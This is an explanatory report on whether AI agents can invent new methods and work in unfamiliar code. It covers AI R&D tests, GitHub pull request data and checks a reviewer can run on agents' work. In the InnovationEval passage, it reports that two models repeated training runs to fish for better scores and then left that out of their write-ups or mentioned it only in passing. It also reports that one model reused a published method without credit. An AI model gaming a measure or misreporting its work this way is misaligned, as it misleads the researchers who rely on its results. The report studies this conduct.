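Epoch AI's InnovationEval tested more directly whether agents could come up with a method they hadn't seen (Owen, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026; Owen and Bye, 2026). Agents had to invent a post-training technique that improved on a strong existing one, with 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two models in the main test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper.

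Epoch measured success as a share of SDPO's improvement:

$$\text{share} = \frac{s_{\text{agent}} - s_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{SDPO}} - s_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement over the existing technique. If the existing technique scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, for example, Sol's would have scored 51.5. A more generous calculation gives 35%, but Sol's technique slowed training considerably, and the lower figure compares scores after similar running times. The improvement also seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

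Both models reported better results than these. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation could produce a higher score. This can make a useless method look good. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average even if nothing has improved. Both models recognised the problem in their transcripts, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

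While Epoch was finishing the study, developers released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO without crediting it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried SDPO but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. Neither model matched the original result.

Astra is also a stronger model than Sol, so its lead does not isolate the benefit of prior exposure to the method. Astra settled two of the Erdős conjectures and Sol settled none, and the answers could not have been in either model's training data. Astra might therefore have beaten Sol at inventing a training method even without exposure to SDPO.

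A fairer comparison uses the same model and changes only the information it is given. Epoch did this by giving Claude Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper. The model still didn't match the original result, so lacking the method was not the only obstacle. Owen and Bye conclude that coming up with ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks.

The comparison is also demanding, because SDPO is a published success and many of the training ideas researchers try never become papers. An agent that does worse than SDPO may still do as well as a typical researcher would with the same 3,000 GPU-hours.

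### Research questions with no fixed target

In Epoch's test, the agents knew which score they had to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a research question and left them to decide what would count as a good answer. The test used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is working with data unlike what it was built for.

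The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls, additional GPU credit, and access to the open web. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents surveyed the literature, repaired failing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. They needed human help only with logistics, such as a bug in the harness, so the engineering was not the problem. Their first ideas were also reasonable and resembled the researchers' own early approaches.

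The agents went wrong when they had to judge what their results meant. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours based on small tests, then argued that no detector of the intended kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that agent's paper, called this step "a huge leap". Both agents were instructed to run an AI reviewer, but this didn't help much. The reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

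GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same mistakes when Kirgis and colleagues gave it the question about tables. Still, the study covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred approaches. The study also didn't test the agents on an open question whose answer the models had seen in training. They might have done badly on that too, in which case novelty would not be the cause.

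These models date from the middle of 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress since. But newer models still have difficulty with less defined work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

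### Method, goal and checking

The four main tests differ in at least three ways that could explain their results.

| Test | Method | Goal | How testers checked the result | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues | known | one definite answer | comparison with an expert's answer | 49 of 50 |
| Adamczewski and Bloom | possibly new | a proof or disproof | a computer program | 2 of 68 |
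| Owen and Bye | new to the older models | a higher score | GPU runs and a reading of the transcripts | 15% of the human gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | left to the agent | a publishable paper | detailed expert review | both rejected |

The results get worse as the method becomes less familiar, but answers in the last two tests also take more effort to check, and the last test has the vaguest goal. The tests differ in difficulty too, since mathematicians had failed to settle the Erdős conjectures for decades. The table alone can't show which difference matters most.

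Claude Fable 5 had the SDPO paper to work from and still fell short, so knowing the method is not always enough. The disproof of the 1931 conjecture shows that an agent can succeed without a published argument, at least if it can assemble one from known parts. An unseen method therefore seems to make failure more likely but not inevitable.

A precise goal is not enough either, since most of the Erdős attempts failed despite having an extremely precise one. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tracked the best results on seven optimisation problems, including the speed of training a small language model, and found no clear acceleration. However, Kirgis and colleagues cite cases in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed measure. In an earlier study, an agent with a similar set-up built and released a phone app, a fairly open goal that can be achieved with familiar methods.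 *Into the Unknown* (2026) gives agents 15 open follow-up problems and grades their work against success conditions that a scientist set for each problem. Running the problems with and without those conditions in the prompt would show how much of the failure comes from an unclear goal.

Easy checking helps an agent find its own mistakes, as it did in the rare programming languages, but it can't supply a missing idea. Astra could test its Lean proofs as often as its budget allowed and still failed on 63 conjectures. Checking more reliably affects which failures a reviewer has to catch. Lean rejects a faulty proof automatically, whereas Epoch's researchers had to examine each submission to discover that the reported gains were partly noise.

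The physics problems fall between these cases. Their answers were quick to check only because an expert had already solved each one. A reviewer checking a new calculation has no reference answer, and may have to spend a day on each of 50 results to find the one that is wrong.

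## Records of agents working in real projects

Researchers chose the tasks in all the tests described so far. Agents also do a great deal of ordinary work in public by opening pull requests on GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which a maintainer, a bot or the developer who started the agent then merges or closes. The AIDev dataset collects agents' pull requests. One release contains 930,292 of them from 116,211 repositories (Russo, 2026, *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*), and a later version contains 2.7 million (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Merged, Not Measured*).

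Most studies use only the part of AIDev that covers repositories with more than 100 GitHub stars, which are users' bookmarks and a rough measure of popularity. Russo's version of this part contains 33,596 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, so the agents in it are well behind current ones.

These records cover far more real work than any benchmark. But they don't show which changes were correct, and developers chose which tasks to give to an agent.

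### Merged code and correct code

Of the merged agent pull requests, 57.7% were merged within six minutes of being opened. Only 39.7% of all the agent pull requests received a review or comment from an account other than the author's, so many were merged with no record that a second person had examined the code.

Rejections are also hard to interpret. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the request, from duplicates, and from failing builds or tests. Of these, only failing builds or tests clearly point to a mistake by the agent. Qi and colleagues looked at 1,262 changes that agents proposed to make software run faster, and found no stated reason for 61% of the rejections.

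The researchers also tested some of these changes by running them. Of 30 merged changes, 18 delivered the speedup the agent had claimed, 3 delivered a smaller one, and 9 made no significant difference or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 altered the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover. Of 23 rejected changes, only 6 delivered the claimed speedup. Maintainers' decisions thus seem to be some guide to correctness, but the two groups aren't strictly comparable. The rejected changes all came with a speed measurement and the merged ones with a change to the tests, and the researchers judged the two groups by different procedures.

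A maintainer's past experience with an agent predicted acceptance better than the content of the change did. Acceptance rose from 31–37% where the agent had the weakest track record in a repository to 70% where it had the strongest. Maintainers may have come to trust the agent or learned which tasks suit it. The increase does not reflect project familiarity in the sense used here, because the model's weights don't change between pull requests.

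Reverts, in which someone later undoes a merged change, are closer to a record of errors. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed merged changes for 90 days and counted 6.1% of those from OpenAI's Codex as reverted, compared with 11.5% for people and 14.5% for the agent Devin. The other three agents did not differ clearly from people. Kraishan counted a change as reverted if a later commit touched the file the pull request had changed most and had a message that suggested a revert. This method can mistakenly count commits that undo somebody else's change to the same file, and it misses cases where a developer rewrites faulty code without calling it a revert.

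Even a perfect count of errors would not show how familiarity affects them, because developers choose which tasks to give an agent. Suppose an agent fails 10% of typical tasks in familiar projects and 40% in unfamiliar ones. Developers on the unfamiliar projects notice this and give it only simple tasks, of which it fails 10%. The agent would then have the same error rate in both kinds of project, even though familiarity makes a large difference to any given task. Developers are often in a position to choose tasks carefully. Russo found that a project's owners or members launched 43.8% of agent pull requests, but wrote only 27.8% of the human ones.

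### How much depends on the repository

Russo measured how long pull requests wait before someone merges or closes them, and how much of the variation in waiting time lies between repositories. The answer takes the form of an intraclass correlation, or ICC:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

Here τ² is the variance in typical wait across repositories, and σ² is the variance in wait among pull requests within one repository. An ICC of 0.4 means that 40% of the total variance in waits comes from differences between repositories.

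In Russo's example, three pull requests in repository A wait 1, 2 and 4 hours, while three in repository B wait 20, 40 and 80 hours. The study uses a logarithmic scale, on which equal ratios count as equal distances. Within each repository, the longest wait is four times the shortest, but B's typical wait is 20 times A's. Most of the variance is therefore between the repositories, and the ICC is about 0.9. If the typical waits stayed the same but the longest wait in each repository were 50 times the shortest, the ICC would fall to about 0.5. A high ICC can thus mean either that repositories differ a lot or that waits within each one vary little.

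For agents, the ICC was 0.50 before any adjustment. Russo then adjusted for the size, date and type of each change, whether it drew any review or comment, which agent made it, and the repository's popularity, language, activity, size and age. This lowered the ICC to 0.39 across 392 repositories (95% interval 0.24 to 0.52), so about two fifths of the remaining variation in waiting time was between repositories. Excluding one unusual repository lowered the ICC further, to 0.31.

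Repositories also differ in how fast they handle people's work, so Russo compared 10,623 agent pull requests with 36,102 human ones in the same 280 repositories, with the same adjustments for both:

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between repositories | 1.09 | 0.62 |
| Variance within repositories | 2.53 | 3.00 |
| ICC | 0.30 | 0.17 |

The variance in waits between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agents as for people (95% interval 1.41 to 2.18). When waits lasted several hours, a repository one standard deviation slower than average multiplied the typical wait by about 2.8 for an agent and 2.2 for a person. Rejection also varied more between repositories for agents, with a variance 2.39 times as large (1.71 to 3.47).

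Project familiarity is one possible explanation. A model knows some projects much better than others, while most regular contributors know their own project well, so agents' results should vary more from project to project than those contributors' results do. Resolve rates also varied widely between the repositories in SWE-Bench Pro. But waiting time doesn't measure error, because a correct fix can wait a week while the maintainer is on holiday and a bad one can be merged within a minute. Rejection is a closer measure of error, but most of its causes are unknown. Russo also had no measure of what any model had seen in training.

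Other explanations fit the figures at least as well. In 285 of the 392 repositories, all the pull requests came from a single agent, so differences between agents can look like differences between repositories. The ICC was 0.21 in repositories where several agents worked, compared with 0.47 in repositories with a single agent. Pull request size also varied more between repositories for agents than for people, and the author sets a pull request's size before any maintainer sees it. Part of the pattern may therefore come from what developers in different projects ask their agents to do.

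### Popularity, age and language

A project's popularity, age and language are rough signs of how much of its code a model was trained on. If they captured familiarity well, and familiarity drove the results, adjusting for them should have removed most of the differences between repositories. Russo's first round of adjustments, which included stars and language, removed 41% of the between-repository variance in waiting time. Adding codebase size and age removed less than 1% of the remaining variance in waiting time and about 9% of the remaining variance in rejection. Russo doesn't report how much of the 41% came from popularity or language alone. Every repository had more than 100 stars, which excluded the projects that models are least likely to have been trained on.

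*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) covers 114,134 pull requests in 391 less prominent Java repositories. The median repository had 3 stars and was 1.3 years old. Pull requests written with an agent's help took a median of 0.6 hours to merge, compared with 9.7 hours for those written by people alone. This difference doesn't show that agents do well on obscure code, because the median repository had only three people opening pull requests, and in a project that small the person who runs the agent probably often merges the result too.

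Studies that try to predict whether a pull request will be accepted mostly find that it depends on the submitter and the project. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), a project's overall acceptance rate was by far the strongest predictor, with an odds ratio of 280. This presumably compares a project that accepts nothing with one that accepts everything. If so, a difference of 10 percentage points would multiply the odds by about 1.8. Projects with more stars had longer reviews. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the submitter's attributes mattered most for both human and agent pull requests.

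Real projects can also provide tasks with known answers. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) had agents review past changes containing bugs that developers had since confirmed. They did not tell the agents that the changes contained bugs. The best model, Claude Opus 5, included the bug in its top five findings in 71.9% of 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source repositories.

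After the researchers adjusted for features such as the size of the change, neither the programming language nor the size of the repository had a significant effect. But all five languages they tested are popular, and models probably know each of them well, so we can't infer from this result how agents would do in a less common language such as COBOL.

On 800 tasks from two private repositories at one large company, performance was up to 25.5% lower than on public repositories. A reviewer could see 46.1% of the public bugs in the changed lines, but only 22.8% of the private ones, and this difference explained a fifth of the drop. Yang and colleagues suggest that missing domain knowledge may explain more of it. But the private repositories were also much larger, averaging over 100,000 source files compared with about 3,000 for the public ones. Two repositories from a single company also can't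 represent private code in general.

Tasks in private repositories vary in difficulty for reasons unrelated to whether the code has been published. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *When Coding Agents Outpace Review*, tested agents on 43 production tasks from mature enterprise codebases and checked each result against a list of requirements that experts had audited. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, averaging 78 out of 100, but it fully completed only 6 of the 43 tasks. Agents tended to leave features unfinished or unconnected to the rest of the program.

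The number of lines and files in a task's solution had almost no correlation with the agents' scores. The share of requirements that an agent had to infer mattered more. Eight models averaged 75.0 on tasks where fewer than a quarter of the requirements were implicit, and 56.8 on tasks where more than half were. None of this work was likely to be in any model's training data, so unstated requirements, which also make work harder for people, explain the difference better than exposure to the tasks in training does.

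### Novelty as a property of a patch

The word "novelty" has a different meaning in Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*. There it is the share of a patch's changed lines that are additions:

$$\text{Novelty} = \frac{\text{lines added}}{\text{lines added} + \text{lines removed}}.$$

A patch that only adds code scores 1, one that only removes code scores 0, and one that replaces ten lines with ten others scores 0.5. The measure does not account for training data. The Django login fix, which adds two lines that models have probably seen many times, scores 1. So do many tasks in the benchmark FeatureBench, whose makers deleted existing code for the agent to restore.

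Shayanfar and colleagues calculated this score from the gold patches of 2,487 Python tasks in five benchmarks and compared it with the results of six combinations of model and harness. Successful runs appeared at both ends of the scale, while a larger share of the failures lay in the middle, where patches both add and remove code. Changing existing behaviour may be harder than adding new behaviour. But these figures are shares of all successes and of all failures, not success rates at each score. More than half of the tasks also came from one benchmark, so the pattern may partly reflect how its makers chose tasks.

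Performance fixes in real projects showed a different pattern. Qi and colleagues found that removed lines made up 26% of the changed lines in merged fixes and 15% in rejected ones, which corresponds to scores of 0.74 and 0.85. The merged fixes were closer to the middle of the scale. Maintainers may prefer fixes that clean up old code, which a benchmark's tests don't reward. The score doesn't measure how familiar the work was to the model in either study.

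### Success by type of task

Acceptance in AIDev also varies with the type of work. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found higher acceptance for documentation across agents. It reached 92% for Codex, compared with that agent's average of 83% over all types of work.

OpenAI has reported larger differences between tasks in its own research work. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use coding agents and where the agents' performance remains uneven. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents finished tasks without human help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs and 25% of the time when writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

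The cause of the 54-point difference is unknown. The models may have been less familiar with serving code, since companies keep much of it private and its methods may be rare in public text. But serving code is also demanding to write and hard to test under realistic load, while monitoring a run mostly means reading measurements and noticing problems. OpenAI could also have trained its models on its own code, so outsiders can't assume that either kind of work was new to the models.

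These rates do not measure how much of the work was correct. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes agents as failing 75% of the serving tasks, but some of those tasks may have been completed successfully after a person stepped in. According to The Rundown AI's coverage of an OpenAI report with figures for August, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention, and the success charts left out uncertain outcomes.

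The estimates have also changed quickly. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate of unaided success rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. A team that measured an agent's success by task type in the spring would have needed to measure it again by autumn.

### When the developer knows the project

Field studies of productivity are harder to interpret because the person using the agent may also be familiar or unfamiliar with the project. In early 2025, METR ran an experiment with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when AI tools were allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

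METR measured time with AI relative to time without it, so this result doesn't mean that the tools made more mistakes in those projects than elsewhere. A developer who knows a project well needs little time without AI. Suppose that an agent gives an expert and a newcomer the same fix, including any errors, and that describing the task and waiting takes each of them 20 minutes. The expert, who could have written the fix in 60 minutes, spends 50 checking it and so takes 17% longer than without the agent. The newcomer, who would have needed four hours alone, spends 100 minutes checking it and finishes in half the time.

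A codebase may be familiar to the developer, the model, both or neither. The maintainer of a well-known library and the model may both know its code. An engineer may know their company's private scheduler thoroughly when the model has never seen it, and a newcomer to Django may know much less about it than the model does. The developers in METR's study were experts on public projects, so the study couldn't separate the effect of their knowledge from the effect of the model's.

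A follow-up study (METR, 2026) included a wider range of projects. It began in August 2025 with 57 developers, who submitted more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. The ten who had been in the first study now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, though the interval runs from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new developers, some of whom worked in smaller and less mature repositories, were 4% faster (interval from 15% faster to 9% slower).

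If models do worse in projects that are less well represented in their training data, we might expect AI to help less in those repositories. But the difference between the groups could easily be chance, and the groups had different developers as well as different projects. METR considers the results unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others from joining. The true speedup was therefore probably larger than the estimates, and the missing tasks were the ones where developers expected the most from AI.

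## Signs of novelty a reviewer can check before reading the work

Records of agents' work in real projects don't show how familiar the model was with the code, so a reviewer has to estimate that from other signs. Some are available before the agent starts and others only after it has run, but none requires reading the change. Each sign tracks only some of the four kinds of familiarity.

| Sign | Where to get it | Familiarity it tracks |
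|---|---|---|
| Release date against training cutoff | package index, changelog, model's documentation | component |
| Public footprint | code hosts, download counts, forums | project, component |
| Closed-book questions | the model, with its tools switched off | project, component |
| Searches of training collections | public search tools | task, component |
| Surprisal | token probabilities | project, component |
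| Similar merged changes | the project's version history | method, and project if the history is public |
| Disagreement between attempts | several runs of the same task | no particular kind |
| Failed imports, repeated look-ups | the agent's log | project, component |

### Release dates and public footprint

The easiest check is to compare two dates for each library with the model's training cutoff. The first is the release date of the version the project installs. The project's files list the version, and the package index (PyPI, for Python) gives its release date. The second is the date of the library's last breaking change, meaning one that stops older code from working, which is in the changelog. If either date is later than the cutoff, the model is probably unfamiliar with at least part of the library.

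The months just before the cutoff are doubtful too, because a model's reliable knowledge may end earlier than its training data. The main evidence for this sign is that models write outdated calls to library functions that have changed.

A recent release date doesn't always mean the task is novel, because a major release may leave every function the task uses unchanged. A reviewer can usually check this in the changelog in a minute. Even a ten-year-old library may barely appear in the training data if it has only a few dozen users.

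For older libraries, the amount of public material about a language, library or project is a better guide. A reviewer can estimate it from repository counts, downloads and forum questions. Only large differences matter. Models that solved nearly every problem in Python mostly failed in esoteric languages with about 2,000 GitHub repositories or fewer, though those languages are also awkward to write.

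Public code isn't always in the training data. Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, took 16,899 one-statement bugs and their fixes from open-source Java projects. They looked for both versions in Stack v2, a 68-terabyte collection of code used to train several open models. They found neither version for 67% of the pairs.

A restrictive licence doesn't guarantee that code is absent from a model's training data. *AgentSeal* lists several ways such code spreads, including forks, mirrors, course projects and copies bundled into other software.

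The footprint also doesn't distinguish documentation of a tool from examples of its use. Tang and colleagues found that agents consistently misused tools for building and monitoring software, and the best agent completed only 20.56% of the monitoring tasks. The tools included `ps` and `iostat`, standard commands with plenty of public documentation. Tang and colleagues suspect that models rarely train on step-by-step records of people using such tools. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the best agent did almost as badly at resolving ordinary issues (23.87%).

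### Closed-book questions

A reviewer can also ask the model about the code that the task will touch, with its tools switched off and no access to the project, and compare its answers with the real code. Ten short questions, such as which file defines a particular class or which arguments a function takes in version 3.2, are enough for a rough idea of how accurately the model can answer from its training alone.

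Correct answers suggest that the agent is familiar with the project or component. Saying it doesn't know suggests that it is unfamiliar, but this is fairly harmless because the agent then has a reason to look up the answer. A confident wrong answer is more worrying, since the agent may write the same thing into the code without checking. It helps to ask about one or two functions that don't exist. If the agent supplies arguments for them, its other answers may be guesses too.

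The file-path test supports the method but also shows its main weakness, which is that descriptive names make a file's location easy to guess. Argument names and default values are harder to guess.

Web search only partly makes up for missing knowledge, because choosing the right search terms also takes knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about MCP (Model Context Protocol). A model that interprets MCP as "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing.

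A closed-book test shows what the model remembers, but an agent that reads the files first may not need to remember anything. The test is therefore most useful when the reviewer doesn't know whether the agent will look things up. The team can reuse the answers for each library until the model or the library changes.

### Searching open training collections

Anyone can search some large open collections of training text. *Infini-gram* (2024) makes this fast with a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by what follows. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so the tool can count them without reading the whole collection. It covers four collections with 5 trillion tokens in total, and counting a phrase in one of them took under 20 milliseconds on average.

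A reviewer could use the tool to compare an old and a new form of a library call. If `violinplot` appears near `bw` a thousand times and near `bw_adjust` ten times, a model trained on similar text will probably use the older form. However, *Counting Clues* (2025) notes that a leading space or a capital letter changes the counts, and that two terms count as occurring together only if they are within 1,000 tokens of each other. The four collections also date from early 2024 or before, so a count of zero for a newer library doesn't show how familiar a current model is with it.

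*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) works in the other direction, from a model's answer back to its training data. It finds the longest passages of the answer that occur word for word in the data, keeps the most distinctive ones, and shows up to ten source documents for each. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data, in about 4.5 seconds. It works only for the Allen Institute's OLMo models, because the search requires the full training data.

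OLMoTrace suits prose better than code. Its matches can't continue past a line break, so they never cover a whole function. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that the tool did much worse than a competing method at finding the source of snippets longer than 15 tokens when their variables had been renamed.

For code, Al-Kaswan and colleagues used Data Portraits, a compact 90-gigabyte index of Stack v2. It stores fingerprints of short stretches of text, and about one search in a thousand wrongly reports a match. The search may miss snippets shorter than 99 characters, not counting spaces and line breaks.

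All these tools can help a reviewer detect task exposure by searching for a distinctive line of a known solution. Their results are weak evidence about commercial models, since few leading models have open training data. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found only two among the 50 best models on a coding leaderboard. Liu and colleagues also warn against treating a match as the cause of what a model wrote.

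Exposure to code in training can even make an error more likely. Al-Kaswan and colleagues gave several models the code that came just before each bug and had them continue it five times. The models reproduced the buggy line far more often than the fixed one, and most often when their training data contained only the buggy version. Having seen only the fix helped little. The models were small (3 to 15 billion weights) and couldn't run tests, so an agent might catch many of the same mistakes.

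### Surprisal and the repetitiveness of code

Surprisal measures how unexpected a piece of text is to a model. For a text of *N* tokens, the average surprisal is the average negative log probability per token:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

A token with a probability of 1/2 contributes 1 bit to the sum, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 contributes 10 bits. Researchers also call *H* the cross-entropy, or just entropy, and 2<sup>*H*</sup> is the perplexity. Pretraining lowers *H*, so text like the training data should have low surprisal.

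Hindle and colleagues applied the measure to code in *On the Naturalness of Software*, long before current language models. They used *n*-gram models, which predict each token from the few before it. English text measured just under 8 bits per token with the best of these models, while some Java projects fell below 2. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) gives a typical difference of 3 to 4 bits between English and Java, which makes code 8 to 16 times as predictable as English.

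Java's simple grammar doesn't explain all of this regularity. Hindle and colleagues trained a separate model on each of ten Java projects, and every model predicted unseen parts of its own project better than it predicted the other nine. Code was also more predictable from programs with the same purpose, such as graphics or mail (a surprisal of about 3 to 4.5 bits), than from programs with other purposes (5 to 5.5 bits). Each project therefore has patterns of its own, which supports treating familiarity with a project as separate from familiarity with its language.

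If most code is predictable, unexpected lines may deserve a closer look. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues, 2015) tested this on 8,296 bug fixes from ten Java projects, with models trained on each project's other files. Lines that developers later corrected had 0.80 to 0.84 bits more surprisal than other lines. For fixes that removed at most two lines, the difference was 1.67 to 1.80 bits.

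The differences are averages, and the two groups of lines overlap heavily. Ray and colleagues scored how well different reading orders expose bugs early. Over the first 5% of lines, reading the most surprising lines first scored only 17% better than reading in random order. The score rose to more than twice that of random order after they adjusted for the type of line (a declaration of a new class is always surprising) and for how often lines of that type had contained bugs.

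### Similar changes already merged

These results also support a much simpler check, which is to search the version history for merged changes of the same kind, such as the last three times someone added an export format. If the project is public, such changes suggest that the model's training data included the method, and perhaps the project itself. If the project is private, they can't have been in the training data, but the agent can read and follow them during the run.

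A case from Ray and colleagues shows how a precedent can expose a mistake. A developer on the Netty project called the method `setSuccess` where the same file had already used `trySuccess` three times. The line's surprisal was almost 6 bits before the fix and 1.3 bits after it.

A precedent can also hide an error. In one case, a developer copied a line containing the variable `maxChunkSize` and forgot to change it to `maxHeaderSize`. The wrong line looked ordinary because the project already contained it, while the correct line was 5.75 bits more surprising. An agent that copies an earlier change can make the same mistake, so the reviewer should first check the places where the new task must differ from the old one.

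### Surprisal in code that models write

People wrote the code in those early studies. An agent mostly chooses tokens to which its model assigns high probability, so its mistakes should be more probable under the model than a person's would be.

Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested 17 measures of uncertainty on four open code models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They scored each measure by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen failing program a higher risk score than a randomly chosen passing one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect measure would score 1. Perplexity scored between 0.52 and 0.67, depending on the model and the set of problems. The best measure in each case scored between 0.60 and 0.70, but no measure was best in every case.

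They also calculated uncertainty from the prompt alone, before the model had written anything, which is closest to rating a task in advance. Most of those scores were between 0.52 and 0.62.

On harder problems that call many library functions, models were sometimes more confident in failing programs than in passing ones. CodeLlama gave its tokens an average probability of 0.956 in failing programs and 0.943 in passing ones. Overall, 6.5% of its programs passed, but none of the 114 in which it was most confident did. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) describes a policy of reviewing code more lightly when the model was confident. With CodeLlama, that policy would have meant lighter review for those 114 failing programs.

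Part of the trouble is that averaging can hide a very unlikely token. Suppose a line has ten tokens, nine with a probability of 90% and one with a probability of 1%. Its average surprisal is 0.8 bits, the same as if every token had a probability of 57%. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) argues that correctness in code depends on a few critical tokens, so it averages only the most uncertain ones. But Rathnasuriya and Yang found that the least confident tenth of the tokens also did a poor job of separating correct programs from incorrect ones. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) likewise concluded that high uncertainty at a token isn't enough to show that the token matters for correctness.

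*Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair* (2024) measured how much a patch changes a model's entropy. This measure separated correct patches from wrong ones that passed the tests more accurately than existing tools did. Comparing two versions of the same code may cancel out differences unrelated to correctness.

Most reviewers can't calculate an agent's surprisal, because it requires the probability of every token, and commercial coding agents usually show only the finished text. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) took its perplexity values from five open models. A team could also score a commercial agent's code with an open model, but the result would measure how familiar the code is to the open model rather than to the agent. Given the weak results and the lack of access to token probabilities, surprisal is hard to recommend as a routine check.

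### Repeated attempts and the agent's log

An agent that has to guess may guess differently each time. A team can run the same task three or four times in fresh sessions, then compare which files each attempt edits and what the finished programs do on the same inputs. The team can automate this comparison, so nobody has to read the code.

The evidence for this sign is weak. Rathnasuriya and Yang sampled up to ten programs per problem and measured how much their text varied. The variation predicted failure only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.51 to 0.63). Text is a crude basis for comparison because two programs can have almost no lines in common and still do the same thing. Comparing the programs' behaviour should work better, but the study didn't test that.

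Attempts may also disagree because the request is vague, which can be fixed by clarifying it. Agreement doesn't prove correctness either, because every attempt may make the same mistake, such as wrongly assuming that the scheduler marks a missing owner with `None`. Four runs also cost four times as much as one, so the check makes sense mainly for important tasks.

A reviewer can check the log of a single run without running the agent again. In Python, the useful entries are failed imports and errors about missing attributes or unexpected arguments. Each one means the agent tried something that doesn't exist in the installed version, which suggests low component familiarity. Repeatedly searching for the same function or rereading the same file suggests low project familiarity, since agents searched and read far more when researchers disguised well-known repositories.

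The agent noticed the errors that appear in its log and has often fixed them by the end. A failed import may only mean that someone forgot to install a package. A log without errors is more worrying if the task uses a library newer than the model and the agent never opened the documentation, because the agent was then probably relying on memory or guesswork.

### What the agent's own confidence is worth

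The simplest check would be to ask the agent how sure it is. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test, run by the firm Artificial Analysis, of factual questions that models may decline to answer. The test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics at launch. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly.

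Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that the rate in November 2026 was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. How much a reviewer can trust a confident answer therefore depends heavily on the model.

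It also depends on the subject. If a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly and guesses at a rate *h* on the rest, the share of its answers that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-a)h}{a+(1-a)h}.$$

Confidence is least informative in unfamiliar subjects, where a reviewer most needs it. For a subject where *a* is 60%, a guessing rate of 59% makes 28% of the answers wrong, and a rate of 11% makes 7% wrong. For an unfamiliar subject where *a* is 20%, the same rates make 70% and 31% of the answers wrong. This comparison assumes that the model guesses equally often in both subjects.

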